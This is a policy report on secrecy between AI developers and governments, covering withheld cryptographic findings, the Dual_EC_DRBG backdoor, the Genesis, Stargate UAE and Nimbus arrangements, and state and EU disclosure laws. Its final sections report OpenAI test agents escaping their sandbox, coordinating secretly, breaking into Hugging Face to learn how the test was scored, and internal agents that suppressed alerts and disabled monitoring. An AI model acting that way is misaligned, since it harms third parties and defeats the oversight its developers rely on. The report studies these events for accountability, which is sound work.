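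Anthropic publishes some of its cryptographic findings. In July it published attacks on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and on a deliberately weakened version of the common cipher AES. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) explains that neither attack affected systems in use. On 16 November Anthropic showed several outside cryptographers a theoretical attack on lattices, the mathematical structures behind the main post-quantum standards. Two weeks later they published CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), which estimates that even 2<sup>1000</sup> operations on a quantum computer would be far too few for the attack to break the smallest versions of the standards. It advises everyone to keep adopting them. Because Anthropic is willing to publish findings that threaten nobody, its reason for withholding the others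 is more credible.

Knodel (2026) argues in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* that responsible communication sometimes means waiting. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, the security and privacy researcher Soghoian (2026) stresses the harm that waiting does. NIST, which sets civilian cryptography standards, named no affected algorithms in its statement of 3 December, so people had to rely on hints from those who might know more. Soghoian fears that panic will lead to hasty upgrades that take important systems offline. He wants the government to brief cryptographers and let them speak publicly, and to make NIST its main voice instead of the NSA.

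### The NSA's conflict of interest

The NSA protects American networks and also breaks into foreign ones. If it helps everyone repair a flaw, it can no longer use that flaw against its targets, so it has a reason to delay the repair. A "first look" at the companies' findings would give the agency time to exploit each flaw before it became public.

The US government weighs these interests in the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, whose charter the White House published in 2017. When an agency learns of a flaw that is new and not publicly known, it submits the flaw to a board that includes the NSA, the CIA and the departments of Commerce, Homeland Security and State. The members consider how widely people use the product, how likely others are to find the flaw, how much damage it could do and how valuable it is for intelligence. If they cannot agree, they vote, and an agency that loses can appeal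 to the National Security Council. If the board decides to keep a flaw secret, it must reconsider the decision every year.

The charter favours disclosure in most cases, but the NSA runs the board's secretariat and takes charge of flaws in NSA-approved cryptography. The government publishes very little about the results. It reported that it had disclosed 39 flaws in 2023, including ten it had kept secret in earlier years, but not how many it was still keeping secret. Keeping a flaw secret can lead to serious harm. In 2017 thieves published an NSA tool that exploited a flaw in Windows, and criminals used it in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted hospitals in England.

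The charter also lets agreements with private partners restrict what the government discloses. The FBI made a similar argument in 2016, after it paid an outside party to unlock the San Bernardino attacker's iPhone. It said that because it had not bought the rights to the technical details, it could not submit the flaw to the review meant to check the government's secrecy.

The companies did not say whether the board had reviewed their findings. The process is also poorly suited to these findings, because it mainly decides whether the government should tell a company about a flaw, and here the companies told the government. The companies could probably publish the findings without breaking classification rules, as long as they had not produced them for the government and the government did not control them. A clearance requirement would change that, because researchers with clearances accept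 a lasting duty of secrecy.

The NSA's public warning is evidence against the suspicion that the agency mainly wants to exploit the weaknesses. If that were its aim, it would have said nothing, because every system that moves to the new standards becomes harder to break into. Soghoian asks whether the agency had found the same weaknesses years earlier. The warning does not show whether it had, and only people with access to classified information can answer that question.

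### Two sets of unexplained numbers

The NSA's past conduct gives people reason to ask. In the 1990s, it generated several of the elliptic curves that later became US standards, including P-256. It produced each curve by putting a number, called a seed, through a function that scrambles its input unpredictably. Anyone could repeat the calculation to confirm that the NSA had not chosen the curve directly, but the agency never explained where the seeds came from. If it had known of a secret weakness that affected one curve in a million, it could have tried millions of seeds until it found a weak curve.

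For more than two decades, people suspected that the NSA had chosen the seeds to create a backdoor (a hidden way in). On 16 October 2026 Anthropic announced, in *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins*, that one of its models had traced the seeds to an ordinary random number generator started from a computer's clock. Valsorda, who had offered a bounty for the answer three years earlier, reproduced the result and described it in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (2026). The finding makes a backdoor much less likely, and the NSA could have avoided most of the suspicion by explaining the seeds when the standard came out in 2000. From his reading of the December guidance, Valsorda thinks the weakness affects Curve25519, which did not come from the NSA's seeds. That would also make a planted flaw less likely.

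The suspicion about Dual_EC_DRBG proved much better founded. In 2006, with the NSA's support, NIST standardized this method for generating the random numbers that encryption keys depend on. It uses two fixed points on an elliptic curve, P and Q. At each step, the generator uses a secret number s to calculate its output from sQ and its next secret number from sP. If whoever chose the points knows a number d for which P = dQ, they can recover sQ from the output by trying about 65,000 possibilities for some missing digits. Multiplying sQ by d gives sP, which gives the generator's next secret number and therefore all its later output.

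Two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, pointed out this possibility in 2007. They could not show that anyone knew d, and the NSA did not explain how it had chosen the points. In 2013 news organisations, citing documents leaked by the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden, reported that the agency had deliberately weakened the standard. Reuters then reported that the security company RSA had received $10 million in a secret contract to make the generator the default in one of its products. RSA denied that it had knowingly weakened the product. NIST withdrew its support for the generator in 2014.

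If the report is right, the case fits mutual shielding very closely. A confidential contract hid the agency's influence from RSA's customers, and the agency's secrecy about the points hid what RSA was selling them. The weakness also left customers vulnerable to others. In 2015 the network equipment maker Juniper found that someone had tampered with its software. Researchers worked out that the intruder had replaced Juniper's own version of Q, which could have let the intruder read customers' encrypted traffic.

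For years, outsiders could not tell whether either set of numbers was safe, and had to decide whether to trust the NSA.

### When withholding is acceptable

Secrecy about the new weaknesses would be easier to trust if it covered as little as possible. The companies have a very good reason to withhold the methods. Withholding the names of the algorithms is a closer call. Confirming them would tell attackers where to look, but a foreign intelligence service can study the NSA's guidance at least as well as Valsorda did, while a hospital's computer staff may not know what to replace first without the names. The case for withholding the discovery dates is weakest. They might help a rival estimate how hard the work was, but they would also show how long the companies and the government waited before warning anyone.

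Neither the companies nor the government has announced a time limit. Mid-2027, the companies' deadline for their own move to the new standards, would be a natural date for a first review. Any extension should depend on how many important systems are still exposed, and someone other than the NSA should have a say in the decision.

Outsiders could confirm some attacks without learning how they work. A practical attack is easy to check, as *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), a post on the cryptographer Matthew Green's blog, explains in connection with HAWK. For the new weaknesses, independent cryptographers could create a new pair of keys, give the company the public key and see whether it can work out the private key. If the attack is still too slow to carry out, they would have to read the mathematics. In either case, they would need permission to tell the public how serious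 the weakness is and whether they agree with the delay. Soghoian understands that the people who know the details are currently sworn to secrecy.

The companies have not promised to publish the details later. A full account would include the methods, the dates and who decided what to withhold. It should also cover whether any agency used the weaknesses while the details were secret, although that part may have to go to a congressional committee in secret.

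## National computing projects in the United States, the Emirates and Israel

AI developers need electricity, land, chips and export licences, and governments control much of the supply. A company that gets these from a state has more to lose from a quarrel with it than one that only sells it software. States and companies already share computing infrastructure on a large scale in the United States, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Israel.

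### The Genesis Mission

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order on 24 November 2025 to apply AI to scientific problems such as nuclear fusion, critical materials and semiconductors. The order compares the mission to the Manhattan Project, but it sets up research tools and partnerships and does not put the development of frontier models under government control. The Energy Department contributes its national laboratories' supercomputers, along with federal scientific data that the White House's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025) describes as the world's largest such collection.

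In December 2025 the U.S. Department of Energy signed memorandums with 24 organisations. The department's *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI among them. According to EnergyNow (2025), Anthropic would supply Claude and a dedicated engineering team to build agents for the laboratories, OpenAI would put its frontier models into laboratory research, and the start-ups Cerebras and Groq would supply chips.

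A memorandum of this kind usually records intentions and leaves the binding terms to later contracts. OpenAI's *Deepening our collaboration with the U.S. Department of Energy* (2025) says its memorandum is meant to "explore opportunities" for more joint work. The department does not seem to have published the memorandums, and their texts differ. FedScoop reported that Radical AI, a New York company, "went back and forth" with the department to fit the text to its speciality.

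The order requires the secretary of energy to set detailed rules on how to protect trade secrets and who owns and profits from inventions, including those from experiments directed by an AI system. Ownership could be hard to settle if a company's model makes a discovery from federal data in a university-run laboratory. Outside companies and researchers must pass vetting and follow the rules on classification, privacy and exports before they can use the data, models or computers. Some of the Energy Department's laboratories design nuclear weapons, so strict vetting is easy to defend. But the order does not tell the department to publish any of these policies, and it sets no deadline for them, although it sets several for other tasks.

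The cooperative research and development agreement, one type of contract the order mentions, has its own secrecy rule. Federal law forbids a laboratory to release its partner's confidential business information. It also lets the laboratory withhold its own results for up to five years if they would have counted as confidential business information had the partner supplied them. This partly fills the gap that Exemption 4 leaves for the government's own tests. If a laboratory found under such an agreement that a company's agent sometimes confused two dangerous chemicals, the department could argue for withholding that result until long after the company had replaced the model.

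The secretary must report to the president every year on the partnerships and their results, and the first report was due by 24 November 2026. Each report goes through the president's science adviser, who also leads the programme. The order requires the reports to cover scientific advances, publications and student participation, but not accidents or failed safety tests.

Congress, the GAO and the department's inspector general can ask for more information. Journalists and researchers can use FOIA, but contractors run nearly all of the laboratories, so a requester may first have to show that a record belongs to the government.

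### Stargate UAE

Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi in May 2025 produced a much larger construction project with fewer published rules. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) announced a planned 5-gigawatt campus, starting with a 1-gigawatt data centre. One gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. The first part, Stargate UAE, "will be built by G42 and operated by OpenAI and Oracle", according to *Global tech alliance launches Stargate UAE* (2025), an official Emirati statement on mohamedbinzayed.ae. Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank are also partners.

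G42, an Emirati AI company, reportedly owns and pays for the campus. In *U.S. AI Statecraft*, a brief for a Georgetown University research centre, Pablo Chavez (2025) expected the UAE to provide land, money and buildings, and the American companies to provide models, software and cloud services.

In the UAE, the state and G42 are hard to separate. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, who controls G42, is the country's national security adviser and the president's brother, according to *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. An Emirati official who suspected G42 of breaking a security rule would thus have to challenge the national security adviser. The UAE also has no general freedom-of-information law. Independent inspection therefore depends mostly on the United States, which controls the supply of chips.

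In return for the chips, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in American data centres. The terms have changed several times. Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump's AI Deals in the Gulf* described the first plan using press reports, and Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* described a partial approval in October 2025. The later terms appear in two official documents, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* and the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026).

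| Date | Who may receive advanced chips | Published conditions |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Reportedly up to 500,000 chips a year for the UAE, a fifth of them for G42 | No details |
| October 2025 | American companies operating in the UAE, but not G42 | Emirati investment in the United States, amount undisclosed |
| November 2025 | G42, up to the equivalent of 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips | "Rigorous security and reporting requirements", without details |
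| July 2026 | G42, its subsidiary Core42, Emirati government agencies and eight American companies, all without a licence | G42's and Core42's approvals expire on 6 April 2027 unless the Commerce Department gives further notice |

The November approval of 35,000 chips was small for a project of this size. Just Security's figure of 2.5 million chips for the whole campus implies about 2 kilowatts per chip. At that rate, the approved chips would use 70 megawatts, about a third of the capacity of the first two buildings.

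The July rule removed that limit and possibly some oversight. The United States usually sets conditions for a buyer in export licences. In 2025 Chavez expected the licences for the UAE to ban Chinese technology and staff, and to require logs, audits and a right of inspection for American officials. The text of the rule has no terms on how to guard a data centre, who may use the chips remotely or whether Americans may inspect them. It is unclear whether G42 must still meet the November security and reporting requirements for chips it now buys without a licence.

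The usual bans on dangerous uses and users still apply, and the Commerce Department keeps an export control officer in the country. An unpublished agreement between the two governments may contain stricter terms. Under the rule, G42 and Core42 will have to apply again if they "fail to become U.S. companies" by April 2027, but the rule does not specify how a firm controlled by an Emirati sheikh would become one.

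An earlier deal shows that the parties could disclose more without revealing anything useful to a thief. When Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in 2024, the two companies signed a binding security agreement, with input from both governments. They have not released the text, but Chavez described its main parts from public sources. G42 must check who its customers are, a joint committee is supposed to review compliance every quarter, and Microsoft can seek financial penalties through arbitration in London. Stargate UAE had no such agreement when Chavez wrote in October 2025.

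In January 2026 a memo from the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, urged the Commerce Department to publish the requirements it had set for G42. Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy wrote in *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (August 2026) that it was unclear what the United States had received for relaxing the controls.

The location of the Stargate UAE campus was also secret, for good reason. Iran fired missiles and drones at the UAE during the war that began in February 2026, and damaged two Amazon data centres there in March. In April, Iran's armed forces released a video with a map purportedly showing the campus, captioned "Nothing stays hidden from our sight." Two people later confirmed to Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops. Iran had apparently learned the location before it was public.

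Emirati officials have since been revising the plan. They will probably spread the later phases over several sites, and they are considering storing the most sensitive data inside mountains. G42 said that work was progressing as planned and that the details were under "continuous review". Details of the air defences can reasonably stay secret, but the companies that rent space on the campus, and their investors, have an interest in knowing that the project they heard about in 2025 may never be built as a single campus.

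Nagraj (2026) reported in *UAE–US AI Campus* on 8 December 2026 that the two buildings for the first 200 megawatts were complete. They are now undergoing pre-opening tests, according to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE*, which the research group updated in November, projects that the full gigawatt will be running around January 2028. Epoch's most recent satellite image of the site was then a year old, so it had to estimate progress partly from the companies' announcements and from a similar building elsewhere in the country.

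### The coded payments in Project Nimbus

In 2021 Google and Amazon signed Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract to provide the Israeli government with cloud computing and AI services, including data centres and software for its data. Few of the terms were public until October 2025, when the Guardian, +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call reported on leaked Finance Ministry documents. The documents included a finalised version of the contract, according to *No restrictions and a secret wink*, +972's article as republished by The Wire.

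The documents describe two unusual demands, one of which deals with foreign courts. A court that orders a cloud company to hand over a customer's data can also issue a gag order, which forbids the company to tell the customer. Israel wanted to know anyway, so the contract reportedly set up a code. The companies would pay Israel a sum that matched the telephone dialling code of the country that made the request, according to Globes' *Amazon, Google communicate with Israeli gov't through secret code*.

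If an Italian court ordered Google to hand over Israeli data and keep quiet about it, Google would pay Israel 3,900 shekels, because Italy's dialling code is +39. For an American order, it would pay 1,000 shekels, because the code is +1. The Guardian reported that the companies had 24 hours to pay. If they thought a gag order barred them from even hinting at the country, they would pay 100,000 shekels (about $30,000), and Israel would know only that some government had obtained its data.

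A state has a reasonable interest in knowing who is reading its files, and governments do overuse gag orders, as Microsoft argued before a judge in its 2016 lawsuit. A coded payment, by contrast, would tell the customer what a court had ordered the company to keep secret, without the judge's knowledge. An auditor who did not know the code would see an ordinary business expense. Lawyers told the Guardian that using such a code could break American law.

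Amazon and Google denied wrongdoing. Amazon said it had no process for getting around its duty to keep lawful orders confidential. Google called the idea that it would evade its legal obligations "categorically wrong" and said that a government's request for bids is not the same as the final contract. Israel's Finance Ministry said the suggestion that it made companies break the law was baseless.

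These denials could be true even if the clause is in the contract, since a company can sign a clause and never use it. Google's point about the request for bids would be a good one if only early documents had leaked, but it is weaker if the finalised contract is genuine. The reports do not seem to include an example of an actual payment. The companies could clear up most of this by publishing the clause. The code is probably the clearest known case of a state asking AI suppliers to promise secret help against other countries' courts, though Engadget's *Google and Amazon's Israeli cloud contracts* treated it as something of a joke.

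The other demand, according to the leaked documents, bars Google and Amazon from restricting or suspending Israel's use of their services, even if Israel breaks their terms of service. Israel had expected legal challenges over its use of the technology in the West Bank and Gaza, and reportedly worried that employees or shareholders would press the companies to withdraw. Google, however, says that its ordinary terms and acceptable use policy apply to Nimbus.

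This goes further than the Pentagon's "all lawful uses" clause, which at least refers to a limit outside the contract. It also weakens a supplier's reasons to look for misuse. If Amazon found that a ministry was using its AI services in a way Amazon forbids, it could not cut the ministry off, and it could less easily say that it had not known. EFF, an American digital rights group, has called on both companies to "tell the truth" about how Israel has used their technology in Gaza.

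Israel's parliament and State Comptroller can examine the ministries' role in Nimbus, and the US Congress could demand information about the companies' role. Palestinians whose data the system may hold have no realistic way to examine either.

### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Microsoft lost the competition for Nimbus but had separate contracts with the Israeli military, and it was still free to cut off a customer. Under pressure from employees and the press, it reviewed this work and said in May 2025 that it had so far found no evidence that anyone had used its cloud or AI products to harm people in Gaza. It added that it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers.

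On 6 August 2025 the Guardian, +972 and Local Call reported that Unit 8200, Israel's electronic spying agency, was storing recordings of huge numbers of Palestinian phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Much of the material was in a data centre in the Netherlands. Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling to carry out a second review.

On 25 September Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, announced that the company had found evidence supporting parts of the report, including the use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. The company had switched off some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's Ministry of Defense because Microsoft's terms ban mass surveillance of civilians.

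Microsoft said it reached this conclusion without reading any of the customer's data. Its reviewers used the company's own records, such as accounts, internal documents and emails. A cloud company can therefore learn a good deal about a secretive customer's work from what the customer buys, as long as the work runs in the company's own data centres. Anthropic could not have done the same for Claude on the Pentagon's classified networks.

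The records already existed in May, but the first review missed what they showed. Smith acknowledged that the reporters' sources had information that Microsoft could not get because of its privacy commitments to customers. The Guardian also reported that some executives feared that employees in Israel had not told the first review everything they knew about Unit 8200's work.

The case is evidence against the idea that governments and companies shield each other, since Microsoft exposed and punished a military customer. But Microsoft acted only after leaks and a newspaper investigation, and cutting off the customer may have done little to stop the surveillance. According to the Guardian, Unit 8200 moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of the August report and planned to transfer it to Amazon's cloud. If the leaked Nimbus terms are genuine and cover that work, Amazon could not follow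 Microsoft's example.

### The agreements that local officials sign

Data centres also need land, water and planning permission, which usually come from local governments. Before a company reveals its plans, it often asks local officials to sign a non-disclosure agreement. Companies do this for ordinary business reasons. Landowners raise their prices when they learn who is buying, and rivals may want the same power supply. An official who refuses to sign may lose the project to another county.

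Nobody seems to have a complete national count. The best available count covers Virginia, which has more data centres than any other state. Eric Bonds, a sociologist at the University of Mary Washington, reported in 2025 that 25 of the 31 local governments there with existing, approved or proposed data centres had signed such agreements. That share may not hold elsewhere, though NBC News also found the agreements to be common in the more than 30 proposals it reviewed across 14 states.

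In 2021, a journalist at *The Oregonian* asked how much water Google's data centres used in The Dalles, a small city in Oregon. A local prosecutor ordered the city to release the figures, but the city sued to withhold them, arguing that they were Google's trade secret. Google paid the city's legal costs. The city gave up in December 2022. The figures showed that Google had used more than a quarter of the city's water in 2021. Officials who had approved Google's expansion had their own interest in keeping that figure secret.

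These agreements concern sites rather than models, and a county planner would rarely know anything about a model's safety. They matter here because they shape a company's first dealings with a government, and because officials may commit to a project before the public learns of it. They can also hide physical risks, such as air pollution from hundreds of diesel generators.

### Whether dependence keeps companies quiet

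A company that depends on a state may hide a safety problem to avoid losing what the state provides. But the same dependence could make the company more open if the state insists on hearing about problems. An example with made-up figures shows how either could happen.

Suppose a company discovers a serious fault in a model that runs on a state's campus. If it reports the fault, there is a 10% chance that officials will hold up a licence worth $5 billion, so reporting costs it $500 million on average. If it keeps quiet, there is a 30% chance that the fault will come out anyway and cost it $1 billion in lost business, or $300 million on average, so the company saves money by hiding the fault. Suppose the state also takes the licence away from any company it catches hiding a fault. Keeping quiet then has a 30% chance of costing $6 billion, or $1.8 billion on average, so the company saves money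 by reporting.

In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) worry about powerful models that developers use internally and never release. They propose that companies could tell governments about these models in exchange for energy and better security. This would probably make companies more open with the state, but it might not make them any more open with the public, because a government that has given a company land and electricity may be as embarrassed by a fault in a model as the company is, and may prefer to hear about it in private.

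Chavez is more worried about foreign states. He thinks American firms might act differently on governance or human rights "to preserve access to funding and markets" in the Gulf. OpenAI has an interest in good relations with Abu Dhabi, where it signed agreements on energy, investment and public services in 2026. *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* (Lee, 2026) also mentions reports that funds in the region were discussing joining a financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion. The same small group could become OpenAI's landlord, customer and investor. That gives the company a motive to keep problems quiet, but there is no public evidence that it has done so.

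Companies do accept secret terms when they badly need something from a state. Arab News' *Nvidia agreed to ‘non public’ conditions with China to get key technology* (2026) reported that Nvidia accepted undisclosed conditions from Chinese regulators to get approval for a deal involving an Israeli company's technology. The conditions became known through testimony. They concerned a takeover, though, and nothing suggests that they covered safety.

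States can also punish a company in one area for a disagreement in another. Anthropic's quarrel was with the Pentagon, but Trump's ban on its technology also covered the Energy Department, which had announced its Genesis partners just over two months earlier. Judge Lin later suspended the ban. Anthropic is also missing from the list of eight American companies that can send chips to the UAE without a licence. The quarrel may not be the reason, since Anthropic had argued for keeping chips in democratic countries and may never have asked to be included. Other developers cannot tell which explanation is right, and that uncertainty alone could make them careful.

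The evidence on the other side is weak. Anthropic publicly refused the Pentagon's terms while it was a Genesis partner, but it was arguing about contract terms and had no fault of its own to disclose. OpenAI published a long report on its agents' attack on Hugging Face even though it relies on both Washington and Abu Dhabi, but Hugging Face would have noticed the attack and could have disclosed it itself. Microsoft's decision to cut off Unit 8200 is even weaker evidence about dependence, because the unit needed Microsoft's storage far more than Microsoft needed the unit's money.

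No public case seems to show a frontier developer hiding a safety problem to protect its power supply, land, chips or licences. This is weak reassurance, since the Genesis agreements are about a year old and Stargate UAE has not opened. An investigator with the power to demand documents could look for such cases by measuring how long a company took to tell anyone about each serious fault it discovered, then checking whether the delays were longer while the company was waiting for government approval.

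## Disclosure laws and their exceptions in California and Europe

A law can require a company to report a fault it would rather keep quiet. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that make frontier developers disclose more about safety, and the European Union's AI Act has a similar aim. All four laws protect trade secrets and national security, so their value depends on who decides what to withhold and who can check that decision.

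### What California requires companies to publish

*California Senate Bill 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It covers developers that use more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations to train a model, and its main duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a "frontier AI framework" that explains how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. A risk is catastrophic if a model could contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also be of a certain kind, such as a cyberattack that a model carries out with no meaningful human oversight.

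When a large company releases a new model, it must publish the model's intended uses and any general restrictions on its use. It must also summarise its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, and state the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. It does not have to publish the tests themselves.

Companies may delete passages if another law requires it, or if this is "necessary to protect" public safety, US national security, or their own trade secrets and cybersecurity. They must then "describe the character and justification of the redaction", as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the full text for five years. For example, a company that removed a paragraph on how a tester got round its safeguards against biological weapons might say it cut the method to protect public safety. Readers would then know that something was missing and roughly why.

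SB 53 does not require anyone to review the redactions developers make in the documents they publish, and it does not expressly give any state office the right to read the full text. The attorney general could probably obtain the full text in a lawsuit, and it should still exist because developers must keep it for five years.

The national security ground is unusual because the company decides when it applies. Under FOIA's Exemption 1, an official must have properly classified the information. Under SB 53, a developer that sells to the Pentagon could delete a passage about a military version of its model on national security grounds even if no official had asked it to. This is sensible when a developer finds a danger before the government does. But it also lets a company cite the government's reason for secrecy as well as its own commercial ones, much as Exemption 4 lets an agency cite a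 company's commercial confidentiality. The main limits are that redactions must be "necessary" and that the developer may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

### Reports that the public cannot request

Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Large developers must also send the office summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, normally every three months.

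SB 53 exempts these documents from the California Public Records Act, so the public cannot get them through a records request. An earlier version of the bill would have made the internal-use assessments public. A bill analysis from the California Legislature lists their removal among the amendments, along with a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

Legislators wrote in the act that the reports could threaten public safety or "compromise the response to an incident if disclosed". That is a strong reason for secrecy in the first weeks, when a report may describe an unfixed flaw, but the exemption has no end date and still applies years after the repair. The office and the attorney general may pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor and the federal government. From 1 January 2027 the office must also produce an annual report on the incidents it has reviewed,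 with the companies' names removed. So few companies train models of this size that the office may struggle to give much detail without identifying one.

The most important exception for partnerships is that SB 53 does not apply "to the extent that it strictly conflicts" with a contract between a federal body and a frontier developer. The word "strictly" suggests that a company is excused only if it cannot obey both the act and the contract, so a contract that merely encouraged discretion would not be enough. But the partners write the contract, and they could include a clause that forbids any report to a state. California might then be unable to check whether the conflict was real, because it could not read the contract.

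Federal law prevails over state law, so a state could not force a company to release classified information even without the exception. The exception therefore matters most for unclassified information protected only by contract. It also covers the confidential reports to the Office of Emergency Services, although the public cannot see those and the security reason for withholding them is weaker.

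### Differences in New York and Illinois

New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) copy much of California's law. Both allow the same redactions and exempt incident reports from records requests. The main differences concern federal contracts and audits.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
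| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with the framework and audit duties from 2028 |
| Usual deadline for an incident report | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Gives way to a conflicting federal contract | Yes | No such clause apparent | No such clause apparent |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year |

A developer in New York or Illinois that wanted to withhold information because of a federal contract would have to justify this under one of the permitted redactions. National security or a federal secrecy law would often be enough, but a promise of secrecy to a customer does not by itself count as a law.

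The Illinois audit has "no analog in California or New York law", according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. An earlier draft of California's SB 53 would have required annual audits from 2030, according to the California State Assembly. In Illinois, the auditor must have no financial interest in the company, and the company may not make payment depend on the result. The auditor can see everything reasonably necessary for the job, including the full text of redacted documents, but the company can forbid copying, restrict note-taking and require the auditor to read documents on its premises.

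This arrangement lets someone check whether a deletion was justified without publishing the secret. However, the auditor assesses whether the company has met its duties under the law, which include following its own framework, not whether a model is safe. The company chooses and pays the auditor. It must publish the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it, but it may redact the report first, and state officials are entitled only to the redacted version. The act does not mention security clearances, and an auditor without one could not examine classified work.

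### The European exclusions

The EU's AI Act mostly requires developers to inform regulators, not the public. Companies that sell the most capable general-purpose models in Europe must test them, assess and reduce "systemic" risks, protect the models from theft, and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The public mainly gets a summary of the content used in training.

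Article 2(3) of the EU's AI Act excludes AI systems that are sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exclusion applies whether a ministry or a private company does the work. Member states regard national security as their own responsibility, so they were unlikely to let the EU inspect their armed forces' software. According to the act's recitals, "exclusively" means that the act covers a system sold for both military and civilian purposes, but not an army's use of that system.

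Under the EU AI Act, a developer that sells the same general-purpose model to banks in Frankfurt and to a defence ministry must test the model and document its risks just as it would if it sold only to the banks. But the act gives the Commission no authority over what the ministry uses the model for or how often the model makes mistakes in that work. If the developer trained a separate version for the ministry alone, that version would probably be outside the act altogether.

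The division is hard to maintain when a fault affects both customers. If the ministry discovered that its copy of the model sometimes disabled its own monitoring, the banks' copy might do the same. The developer would need to include the fault in its risk assessment for the civilian product. But the ministry might never tell the developer about the fault, or a secrecy clause in the ministry's contract could stop the developer from explaining how it had learned of it.

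Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires the Commission, national authorities and anyone else who helps to apply the act to keep the information they obtain confidential. It specifically protects trade secrets and source code, public and national security, continuing investigations and classified information. It adopts exceptions from the EU's trade secrets directive, including one for revealing wrongdoing to protect the general public interest. EU residents can also ask the Commission for documents under a separate regulation. Officials may refuse in order to protect a company's commercial interests or an investigation, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. California's exemption for incident reports includes no such public interest test.

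### How the Hugging Face break-in became public

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit software flaws. It had reduced the models' tendency to refuse such work and turned off the filters it uses for customers. According to OpenAI (2026), the models had no direct internet access, but they found a previously unknown flaw in a program that delivered software to the test environment. They moved through the company's research network to a machine with internet access. They guessed that the platform Hugging Face might hold the test's solutions and broke into its servers with stolen credentials and other previously unknown flaws. They also used accounts on four other services.

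Hugging Face disclosed the incident first, reporting on 16 July that an AI-powered attack had breached its systems, as described in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation*. OpenAI said on 21 July that its models were responsible. On 28 July, OpenAI added details and Hugging Face published a 23-page report to which OpenAI had contributed. Fortune (2026) described strong pressure on OpenAI from security researchers and executives to say more.

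OpenAI said that its own security team had discovered the unusual activity, but its July posts did not give the date. Gridinsoft's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Hugging Face—and Went Unnoticed for Days* cites a Reuters report of 24 July in which unnamed sources said the company had not noticed the activity for a week.

OpenAI had also invited METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, to study how the agents behaved. Their findings appeared on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI had said in July that the models were after the test's solutions, but METR concluded that their main motive seemed to be learning how the test was scored. The outside investigation changed the explanation for the attack,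 but it happened only because OpenAI agreed to it. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reported that OpenAI had still not disclosed everything.

None of this seems to have come from a report under SB 53. OpenAI's July posts do not mention one, and if the company filed one, the public could not request it. OpenAI may not have had to file a report. Three of the law's four kinds of critical safety incident require death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk, and the break-in does not seem to have caused any of these. The fourth covers a model that "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to get around its controls in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, except in tests designed to provoke such deception. OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking, so that exception may not apply, but exploiting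 a software flaw is not obviously deception. The law was written partly to reveal such events, but it may not have covered this one, which is among the most serious escapes yet known.

A later discovery fits the definition better. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). The announcement is also evidence that a company will sometimes publish a failure that no outsider could have noticed.

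### The lawsuit and the Commission's questions

State attorneys general soon wanted more information than OpenAI had volunteered. Fifteen states demanded transparency from the company, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation and sued OpenAI on 16 November. Bonta called the attack "entirely foreseeable" given OpenAI's poor security, according to *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026).

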